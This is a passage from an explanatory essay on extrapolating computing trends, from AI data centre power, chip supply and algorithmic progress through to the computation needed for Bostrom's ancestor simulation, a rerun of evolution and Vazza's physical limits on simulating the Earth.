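| Cost | $14 billion | $36 billion | $25 billion |

The power figure for Colossus 2 is the 946 megawatts its computing hardware needs plus 40 per cent for cooling and other overheads, the default allowance for sites of this kind in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The cost may include things the forecast left out, such as buildings.

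Colossus 2 was therefore nearly a year ahead of the forecast, because the forecasters had underestimated how much a company would build in one place. They had judged efficiency and price fairly well. Their forecast for June 2026 implied 1.2 kilowatts and $28,000 per H100 equivalent, and Colossus 2 needed 1.2 kilowatts and cost about $32,000 for each. They had warned that using the growth rate of company-owned machines alone would give higher figures. That rate, 2.7 times a year, gives about 690,000 H100 equivalents for June 2026.

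The power limit has not stopped growth yet. By November 2026, the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware alone. That is at the bottom of the 1 to 5 gigawatt range that Epoch AI's 2024 study gave for a single site in 2030. The largest site Epoch AI expects by 2028 would have 2,263 megawatts, or about 2.7 gigawatts with overheads. This is higher than Pilz and colleagues' figure for 2028, but power would then have to more than triple in about two years to reach 9 gigawatts by June 2030.

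Chip supply has also grown quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the world total in January, and by June Epoch AI had raised its estimate of sales up to the end of 2025 to 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI says the total tripled during 2025, so about 13 million were added that year. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027. The 2024 study estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require about 100 million worldwide by 2030.

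Money may now be the factor to watch. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4 per cent of US economic output in early 2026, double its earlier share. That investment would exceed the whole economy within four years if it tripled every year, or within about six if it doubled. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was also on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference, and Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But that argument would be hard to make for another decade of growth at this pace.

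### Better algorithms lower the requirement

So far the requirement has stayed fixed while the machines improved. Better algorithms reduce it, and the two effects add. If machines gain b orders of magnitude a year and the requirement falls by a orders of magnitude a year, then

waiting time = D / (a + b)

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That makes *a* about 0.45, nearly as large as the contribution of tripling budgets. But the 95 per cent interval for the halving time runs from five to 14 months, so ten years of progress could reduce the computation needed by anything from 400-fold to 17 million-fold.

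In the example with a $50 billion ceiling, the million-fold run arrived in 2052. If algorithms improve at the central rate, a model could match the performance that run would have had with 2025 methods by early 2032. The interval gives dates from 2030 to 2035. Algorithmic progress therefore matters more than the ceiling in this example, if it continues and applies to very large runs.

The second condition is uncertain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements on small models and estimated their combined gain at less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by the earlier work. They attributed much of the difference to the transformer, a new type of model whose advantage grows with the size of the run. If so, a single average rate can be wrong for both small and large models.

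A better algorithm also sped up simulations of gravity. In 1986 Josh Barnes and Piet Hut published a tree method, which treats distant groups of particles as single masses. If it needs about 1,000 calculations per particle, each step of the Millennium Simulation takes 10^13 calculations. Calculating the force between every pair of particles would take five million times as many. At their pace before 2008, the fastest supercomputers needed about 26 years to become five million times faster.

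The tree method also changed the slope of the trend. A machine 100 times as fast can handle only ten times as many particles in the same time with the all-pairs method, but nearly 100 times as many with a tree. A chart of particle counts would therefore become about twice as steep after the switch, even if computers kept improving at the same rate.

Forecasters can't assume that algorithms will improve much in every field. Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* and found that about half had improved little or not at all. Only 14 per cent had improved enough to transform how people could use them.

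Sometimes a new method avoids the simulation altogether. Conventional weather forecasts simulate the movement of air step by step on a supercomputer. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a model trained on decades of past weather. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single AI chip, and it was more accurate than the leading conventional model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. But it used a coarser grid than that model, and its training data came partly from conventional simulations. GraphCast sharply reduced the computation needed to forecast the weather, but a detailed simulation of the atmosphere still takes as much computation as before.

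### Do factor models forecast better than a single line?

Splitting a trend into factors improves a forecast only if the forecaster knows something about a factor that its past growth doesn't show, such as a limit on its size. Otherwise the forecast stays the same, because least-squares lines fitted to the logarithm of each factor over the same dates have slopes that add up exactly to the slope for the total.

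Even then, the limit changes the forecast only for milestones beyond the bend. In the example with a $50 billion ceiling, a run 100 times larger becomes feasible in 3.2 years with or without the ceiling. For a run a million times larger, the forecasts with and without the ceiling differ by almost 18 years.

The best systematic evidence is indirect. Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts of costs based on actual production were hardly better than those based on a simple time trend. A real forecaster would have had to predict production as well, and a factor model needs such a forecast for every factor.

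Individual forecasts have had mixed success. Simon and Cotra, who examined the causes of the growth, made more accurate forecasts than the trend lines of their day. Kogge was far too pessimistic about the years after 2015, and neither Carey nor Lohn and Musser could tell from the cost of the 2018 trend how fast spending would grow after that trend ended.

Nvidia's revenue from data centres rose from $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI. Hardly any past data could have revealed this growth in advance. A forecaster in 2022 who split training compute into the number of chips, their speed and the length of training would have chosen the right factors but still missed most of the growth, because it depended on how many people would want to use chatbots.

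Constraint forecasts also tend to put the bend too early, because an engineer can list today's obstacles to a larger machine but not all the ways around them that others will find in the next ten years. Extrapolating a straight line, by contrast, predicts no bend at all. The factors also compensate for one another, as they did after Dennard scaling ended, so when one stalls, total growth often slows only later.

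A bend is easiest to foresee when it is due sooner than a new data centre could be built. Large data centres take up to two years to build, and satellites can photograph them under construction. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the known sites and concluded that the record for computing power at one site was unlikely to grow faster than its recent trend before the end of 2028. It listed nothing larger than Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100 equivalents until October 2027. But by August it expected Colossus 2 itself to expand to 1.8 million in early 2027.

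## Can the method date simulations far larger than any yet run?

Extrapolation can date a simulation of every human mind in history, but the date may fall in the 2030s or after 3000, depending on the growth rate the forecaster chooses. For a computation millions or billions of times larger than any so far, a forecaster has only the physical limits on all computers and an estimate of the computing required.

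### Every human mind in history

The best-known requirement comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, imagined a distant civilisation that simulates the mental lives of all its ancestors. He put the speed of one brain at 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second and multiplied:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds a year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second

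Bostrom estimates 10^33 to 10^36 operations. Multiplying his figures gives 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, about 15 times as much, though he says an error of several orders of magnitude would not affect his argument.

The calculation covers only brains. Bostrom thought the world around them would add little computation, because a simulation only has to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything odd. It could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in a highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looked through a microscope. If anyone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memories, or go back a few seconds and run that part again.

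Computers inside the simulation are an exception, because people can check their results. Bostrom thought the simulators might have to simulate these computers down to individual logic elements. In 2003 this hardly mattered, but he noted in a footnote that simulating our computers might eventually take more computation than simulating our brains.

AI chips could soon perform more operations a second than all human brains combined. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, or 2 × 10^22 operations a second. Eight billion brains at Bostrom's lower figure perform 8 × 10^23, only 40 times as many. If the total for chips grows 2.5 times a year, it will pass the lower figure for brains around 2030 and the higher one around 2037. This growth would not affect a simulation of history up to 2003, but one that continued into the 2040s might use most of its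 computing power to simulate data centres.

### Rerunning evolution

A larger target is to repeat the evolution of nervous systems and see intelligence emerge again. Cotra estimated the computation for this in her 2020 report. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her reasoning. Over the past billion years, she argued, our average ancestor was probably tiny, with about as much computing power as a nematode worm. She assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time and that together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s, which is 10^4 each. Over roughly 10^16 seconds this gives

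10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt use thermodynamics to produce an alternative estimate of 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of Cotra's figure, but the two are close for numbers this rough. Both estimates count only the computation in nervous systems. Sempere objects that the animals also need an environment, which the simulation would have to include.

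One rerun also might not be enough. Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) points out that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. If it evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, the simulators should expect to need about a million reruns, or 10^47 FLOP.

Cotra used 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound on the computation needed to develop human-level AI, since engineers should be able to do better than blind evolution. She assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two years until it reached about 10^36 FLOP.

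### Simulating physics on a grid

Some physicists simulate nature at a much lower level than that of brains. Their lattice calculations divide space and time into a grid and work out how quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, behave on it. In 2012 Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage extrapolated the growth of these calculations, which then covered a region about 10^−14 metres across, only slightly wider than an atomic nucleus.

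A region one metre wide would be 14 orders of magnitude wider. The grid has four dimensions, counting time, so if the simulated time grows in proportion to the width, the number of grid points rises by

4 × 14 = 56 orders of magnitude

At the supercomputer pace from Roadrunner to Frontier, 1,000 times in 14 years, that takes about 260 years.

Beane and his colleagues also asked what we would notice if our own universe ran on such a grid. A grid can't carry waves much shorter than its cells, and the most energetic particles have the shortest waves. Vazza (2025) reports in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* that they used the energies of cosmic rays to set a limit of about 2 × 10^−27 metres on the spacing. Lattice calculations typically use a spacing of around 10^−16 metres. Refining the grid that much would multiply the number of points by about 10^43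 and add another 200 years to the wait.

The three physicists proposed testing whether the most energetic cosmic rays favour some directions over others, as they should on a cubic grid. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, doubts that the test would reveal much, since physicists already use improved methods that remove this effect. He also thinks covering the observable universe with a uniform grid would be extraordinarily wasteful.

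Even exponential growth in computing is too slow to make large simulations of some quantum systems feasible. In 2017 Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin studied a class of systems for which a standard method becomes exponentially harder as particles are added. If each extra electron doubles the memory required, a machine with 1,000 times the memory can handle only about ten more electrons. Simulating a few hundred electrons would require storing more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers, or fake the results of experiments without calculating all the physics.

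### Dates from the 2030s to the fourth millennium

The largest training run with a published estimate, Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Treating one of Bostrom's operations as one FLOP, the gap to his range is

log₁₀(10^33 / (5 × 10^26)) = 6.3 orders of magnitude

log₁₀(10^36 / (5 × 10^26)) = 9.3 orders of magnitude

The table uses the growth rate for leading AI models since 2020, the growth rate for supercomputers from 2008 to 2022, and 2 per cent a year. The last is roughly how fast a rich economy grows, and it would apply if computing stopped getting cheaper and budgets only kept up with the economy.

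| Growth in the largest run | Orders of magnitude a year | 10^33 FLOP | 10^36 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 0.70 | 2034 | 2038 | 2045 |
| 1,000 times in 14 years | 0.21 | 2054 | 2068 | 2092 |
| 2 per cent a year | 0.0086 | 2758 | 3107 | 3688 |

For Bostrom's range, the wait is 9 to 13 years at the fastest rate, 29 to 43 years at the supercomputer rate, and roughly 700 to 1,100 years at the slowest rate. Correcting his multiplication adds less than two years at the fastest rate, five or six at the supercomputer rate, and 137 at the slowest.

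The waiting time is the gap divided by the growth rate, and the rate affects the forecast more because it varies more. Bostrom's uncertainty about the brain makes the larger gap only one and a half times the smaller one, while the fastest rate in the table is 81 times the slowest.

The forecaster has to decide which growth rate to use, because past data show how fast computing grew in a given period but not how long that growth will last. This choice affects the forecast more than ordinary noise does. If the supercomputer record stays as noisy as it was before 2008, the random-walk formula gives a standard deviation of about ten years for the 43-year wait. Choosing the AI rate shortens that wait by 30 years, and choosing 2 per cent lengthens it by more than 1,000.

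The growth rate can also change. If the largest run grew fivefold a year until mid-2030 and then at the supercomputer pace, it would reach 10^33 FLOP in 2043 and 10^36 in 2057. If growth instead fell to 2 per cent a year in 2030, the largest run would not reach even 10^33 until about 2356. Five years of fast growth would cover more than half of the orders of magnitude to 10^33, but the time needed for the rest depends on the growth rate after 2030.

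The fastest row is hard to believe because of the cost. If the computation a dollar buys keeps growing 49 per cent a year from Grok 4's level, the run in 2034 would cost about $27 trillion, nearly a year's output of the US economy. The run in 2038 would cost over 40 times what the world produces in a year.

Daniel Dewey's estimate for the next 20 to 50 years is closer to the middle row. The largest training run he projects, 10^34 FLOP, is within Bostrom's published range but just below the corrected one. At the supercomputer pace, the record would reach that size in 2059. Dewey does not treat it as a firm maximum in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, because breakthroughs could bring hardware much closer to its physical limits.

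### How close are computers to the limits of physics?

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A conventional computer erases information constantly. When it adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, for instance, nobody can recover the original numbers from the result. The minimum for each erased bit is

energy = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. If each operation erased only one bit, the top of Bostrom's range would need

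10^36 × 2.9 × 10^−21 ≈ 2.9 × 10^15 joules

A one-gigawatt power station produces that much in about 33 days. Real operations erase more than one bit, and at 1,000 bits each, the run would need 1,000 such stations for the same period, which a large country could still supply.

Today's machines are nowhere near this limit. Frontier and LineShine use about 2 × 10^−11 joules per operation, nearly seven billion times the minimum for one bit. At that efficiency, 10^36 operations would use more electricity than the world now generates in 150,000 years.

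The speed per watt of leading AI supercomputers has grown by 34 per cent a year. At that rate, computers would reach Landauer's limit around 2080 if each operation erases 1,000 bits, or around 2100 if it erases one. Both dates are later than the forecasts for a run of 10^36 FLOP in the table's first two rows, so the limit would not prevent either forecast from coming true, although chip makers may well run into other obstacles long before 2080. In principle, a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could avoid most of the energy needed to erase bits.

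Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated a limit on speed in 2000. Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly any system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the limit depends on its energy E:

maximum operations a second = 2E / (π × ħ)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. If all the mass in one kilogram of matter became usable energy, the computer could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second on roughly 10^31 bits. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and its contents would be more like a nuclear explosion than a chip.

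Bostrom relied on more modest designs. The engineer Eric Drexler described a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10^21 instructions a second. A billion of these would fit in a cube about ten metres wide and could perform 10^36 operations in 12 days. Another author whom Bostrom cites estimated 10^42 operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. That computer would do the same work in a millionth of a second, and Cotra's rerun of evolution in a tenth of a second.

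Lloyd's limit also shows that fivefold growth can't last very long. At that rate, 100-day runs would need the fastest possible one-kilogram computer by about 2070 and one with the mass of the Earth by about 2105.

In 2004 the cosmologists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman derived a limit on the total computation any civilisation can do, however much matter it uses. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant matter is moving permanently out of reach, and a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. They estimated that it could process about 10^120 bits. Reaching that number from a single bit takes 399 doublings, or just under 600 years at one every 18 months, and they concluded that Moore's law could not last longer than that.

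Suto's date of 2348 for simulating every particle of dark matter falls within those 600 years, but his 10^83 particles are about 1,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe. His box holds so many because he assumed each particle has about a millionth of the mass of a hydrogen atom. At 12.8 bytes per particle, as in the Cosmo-π simulation, every atom in the observable universe would have to store about 100,000 bits. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer stores only about 17,000 bits for each hydrogen atom's worth of mass. Suto's trend line passes the number of atoms in about 2335, and the past data contain no sign that this would be a problem.

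### Vazza's case against simulating the Earth

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that nobody could simulate our world in a universe with physics like ours. He starts from the most information that a region of space can hold:

maximum bits = 2π × energy × radius / (ħ × c × ln 2)

where c is the speed of light. He then uses Landauer's formula to find the energy needed to write that much information once, at the temperature of deep space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. The table gives his results with the energy in joules.

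| What the simulation covers | Finest detail (metres) | Bits | Energy to write them once (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 1.6 × 10^−35 | 3.5 × 10^124 | 9 × 10^101 |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10^−35 | 10^75 | 3 × 10^52 |
| Earth | 1.2 × 10^−23 | 1.7 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^28 |

The first simulation is impossible because it needs about 10^30 times as much energy as the observable universe contains. Writing the data for the second would require converting the mass of more than 100,000 suns into energy, and roughly the same again for every time step.

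The third needs only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about two minutes, but it still needs a vast number of operations. Vazza based its level of detail on a neutrino, a particle that can pass right through the Earth, with an energy of about 10^17 electronvolts. He argues that following such a particle requires cells as small as its wavelength and time steps of 4 × 10^−32 seconds. One simulated second then takes about 4 × 10^82 operations, even at one operation per bit per step. That is 46 orders of magnitude more than Bostrom's highest figure for all of human history.

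Vazza imagines using a microscopic black hole, just large enough to hold the data, as the computer. It would take between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (His preprint gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his own figure in seconds converts to about a tenth of that.) The energy needed is also prohibitive if the computer has to erase every bit at each step. On his figures, one simulated second would use about 10^60 joules, over four times the energy in the mass of the Milky Way.

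These results depend heavily on which experiments the simulators have to reproduce. The well-established cosmic neutrinos have energies up to about 2 × 10^15 electronvolts, a fiftieth of the energy of the neutrino Vazza used. Using those instead would allow cells 50 times wider and reduce the computation by a factor of 50^3, or 125,000. Vazza also considered a time step of 10^−20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured in a laboratory. With that change alone, his black hole could simulate a second in a few minutes to a few hours.

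Bostrom says that calculations like Vazza's wrongly assume a simulation has to include everything. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. The accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that simulators have to produce convincing experiences, not a complete physical world. When a detector records a neutrino, the simulators would only have to make the detector give a plausible reading.

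Vazza had considered simulating only brains. He accepts that simulating one person's experience faces no obvious physical limit. With many people, he argues, the simulators need a consistent shared world, and once people do experiments, this soon requires a very detailed model of the Earth. The essay replies that he asserts but does not show that such detail is needed, and that observations have to agree only where somebody checks.

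The essay is right that Vazza doesn't calculate how much computation it would take to keep people's observations consistent, but neither does Bostrom. His simulators have to monitor every brain, anticipate what each person is about to examine, and invent details that agree with everything anyone has seen before. His estimate of 10^36 operations includes none of that work. The essay also cites research that puts human thought and behaviour at only about ten bits a second, and suggests that experience might take little computation to simulate. But a brain may do an enormous amount of computation to produce those ten bits.

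Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, raises the possibility of reversible computing. Vazza had already noted that even reversible computers must erase information to correct errors, because correction turns several wrong states into one right one. Cannon answers that this erasure might take far less energy than Vazza assumes. That could greatly reduce Vazza's energy total, most of which comes from erasing all the data at every step. Cannon's other main argument is that our world exists, so something must have the energy to run it, which is true but doesn't show that a computer could run a copy.

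In an April 2026 social media post, Vazza (2026) stood by his result and said he had tested only the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test. His calculation is good evidence against a full physical simulation of the Earth, but it doesn't test the much smaller computation that Bostrom described.

### Does anyone need a date?

Bostrom didn't try to predict when such a simulation would happen. He wanted to know how likely it is that we are living in one, and he said his argument would work equally well if the necessary technology took hundreds of thousands of years to arrive. His formula for the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated has no term for time:

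fraction simulated = (p × q × N) / (p × q × N + 1)

Here p is the share of civilisations like ours that survive long enough to build such computers, q is the share of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and N is the average number of simulations each interested civilisation runs. If p and q are both one in a thousand and N is a billion, then p × q × N is 1,000, and 99.9 per cent of people are simulated. The planet-sized computer could run a billion simulations of history in about four hours, even at the corrected upper figure of 1.5 × 10^37 operations each.

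Uncertainty about growth rates doesn't affect this argument if the requirement is far below the physical limits and civilisation lasts. A slow rate delays the first simulation by centuries, but a civilisation that survives for a million years still has time to run it.

The argument is more vulnerable to an error in the estimate of how much computing is required, although Bostrom left a wide margin. If a simulated brain had to include the chemistry of metabolism, which Sandberg and Bostrom put at 10^25 FLOP/s per brain, the total for human history would rise to about 1.5 × 10^45 operations. The planet-sized computer would still finish in 25 minutes. If the simulated brain had to include individual molecules, at 10^43 FLOP/s per brain, the same computer would need almost 50 trillion years. Nobody yet knows how much detail a mind requires, or whether a simulated brain would be conscious, though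 Bostrom assumes it would be.

People may also never build such a simulation. Bostrom lists this as one of three possible conclusions of his argument, along with extinction and our almost certainly being simulated ourselves. A very advanced civilisation might learn nothing new from re-creating its past, or might ban it because the simulated people would suffer. He points out that almost everyone would have to refrain, since a few exceptions with powerful computers could run enormous numbers of simulations. In *Simulation Inferences*, Gwern finds such universal lack of interest implausible because historians would love to rerun the past.

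Cosmologists stopped at around four trillion particles when they could probably have simulated more, which is a small reason to take Bostrom's second possibility more seriously. But a few research teams made that choice over a few years. For the possibility to be true, almost every advanced civilisation would have to make a similar choice and keep to it for as long as the civilisation lasted.
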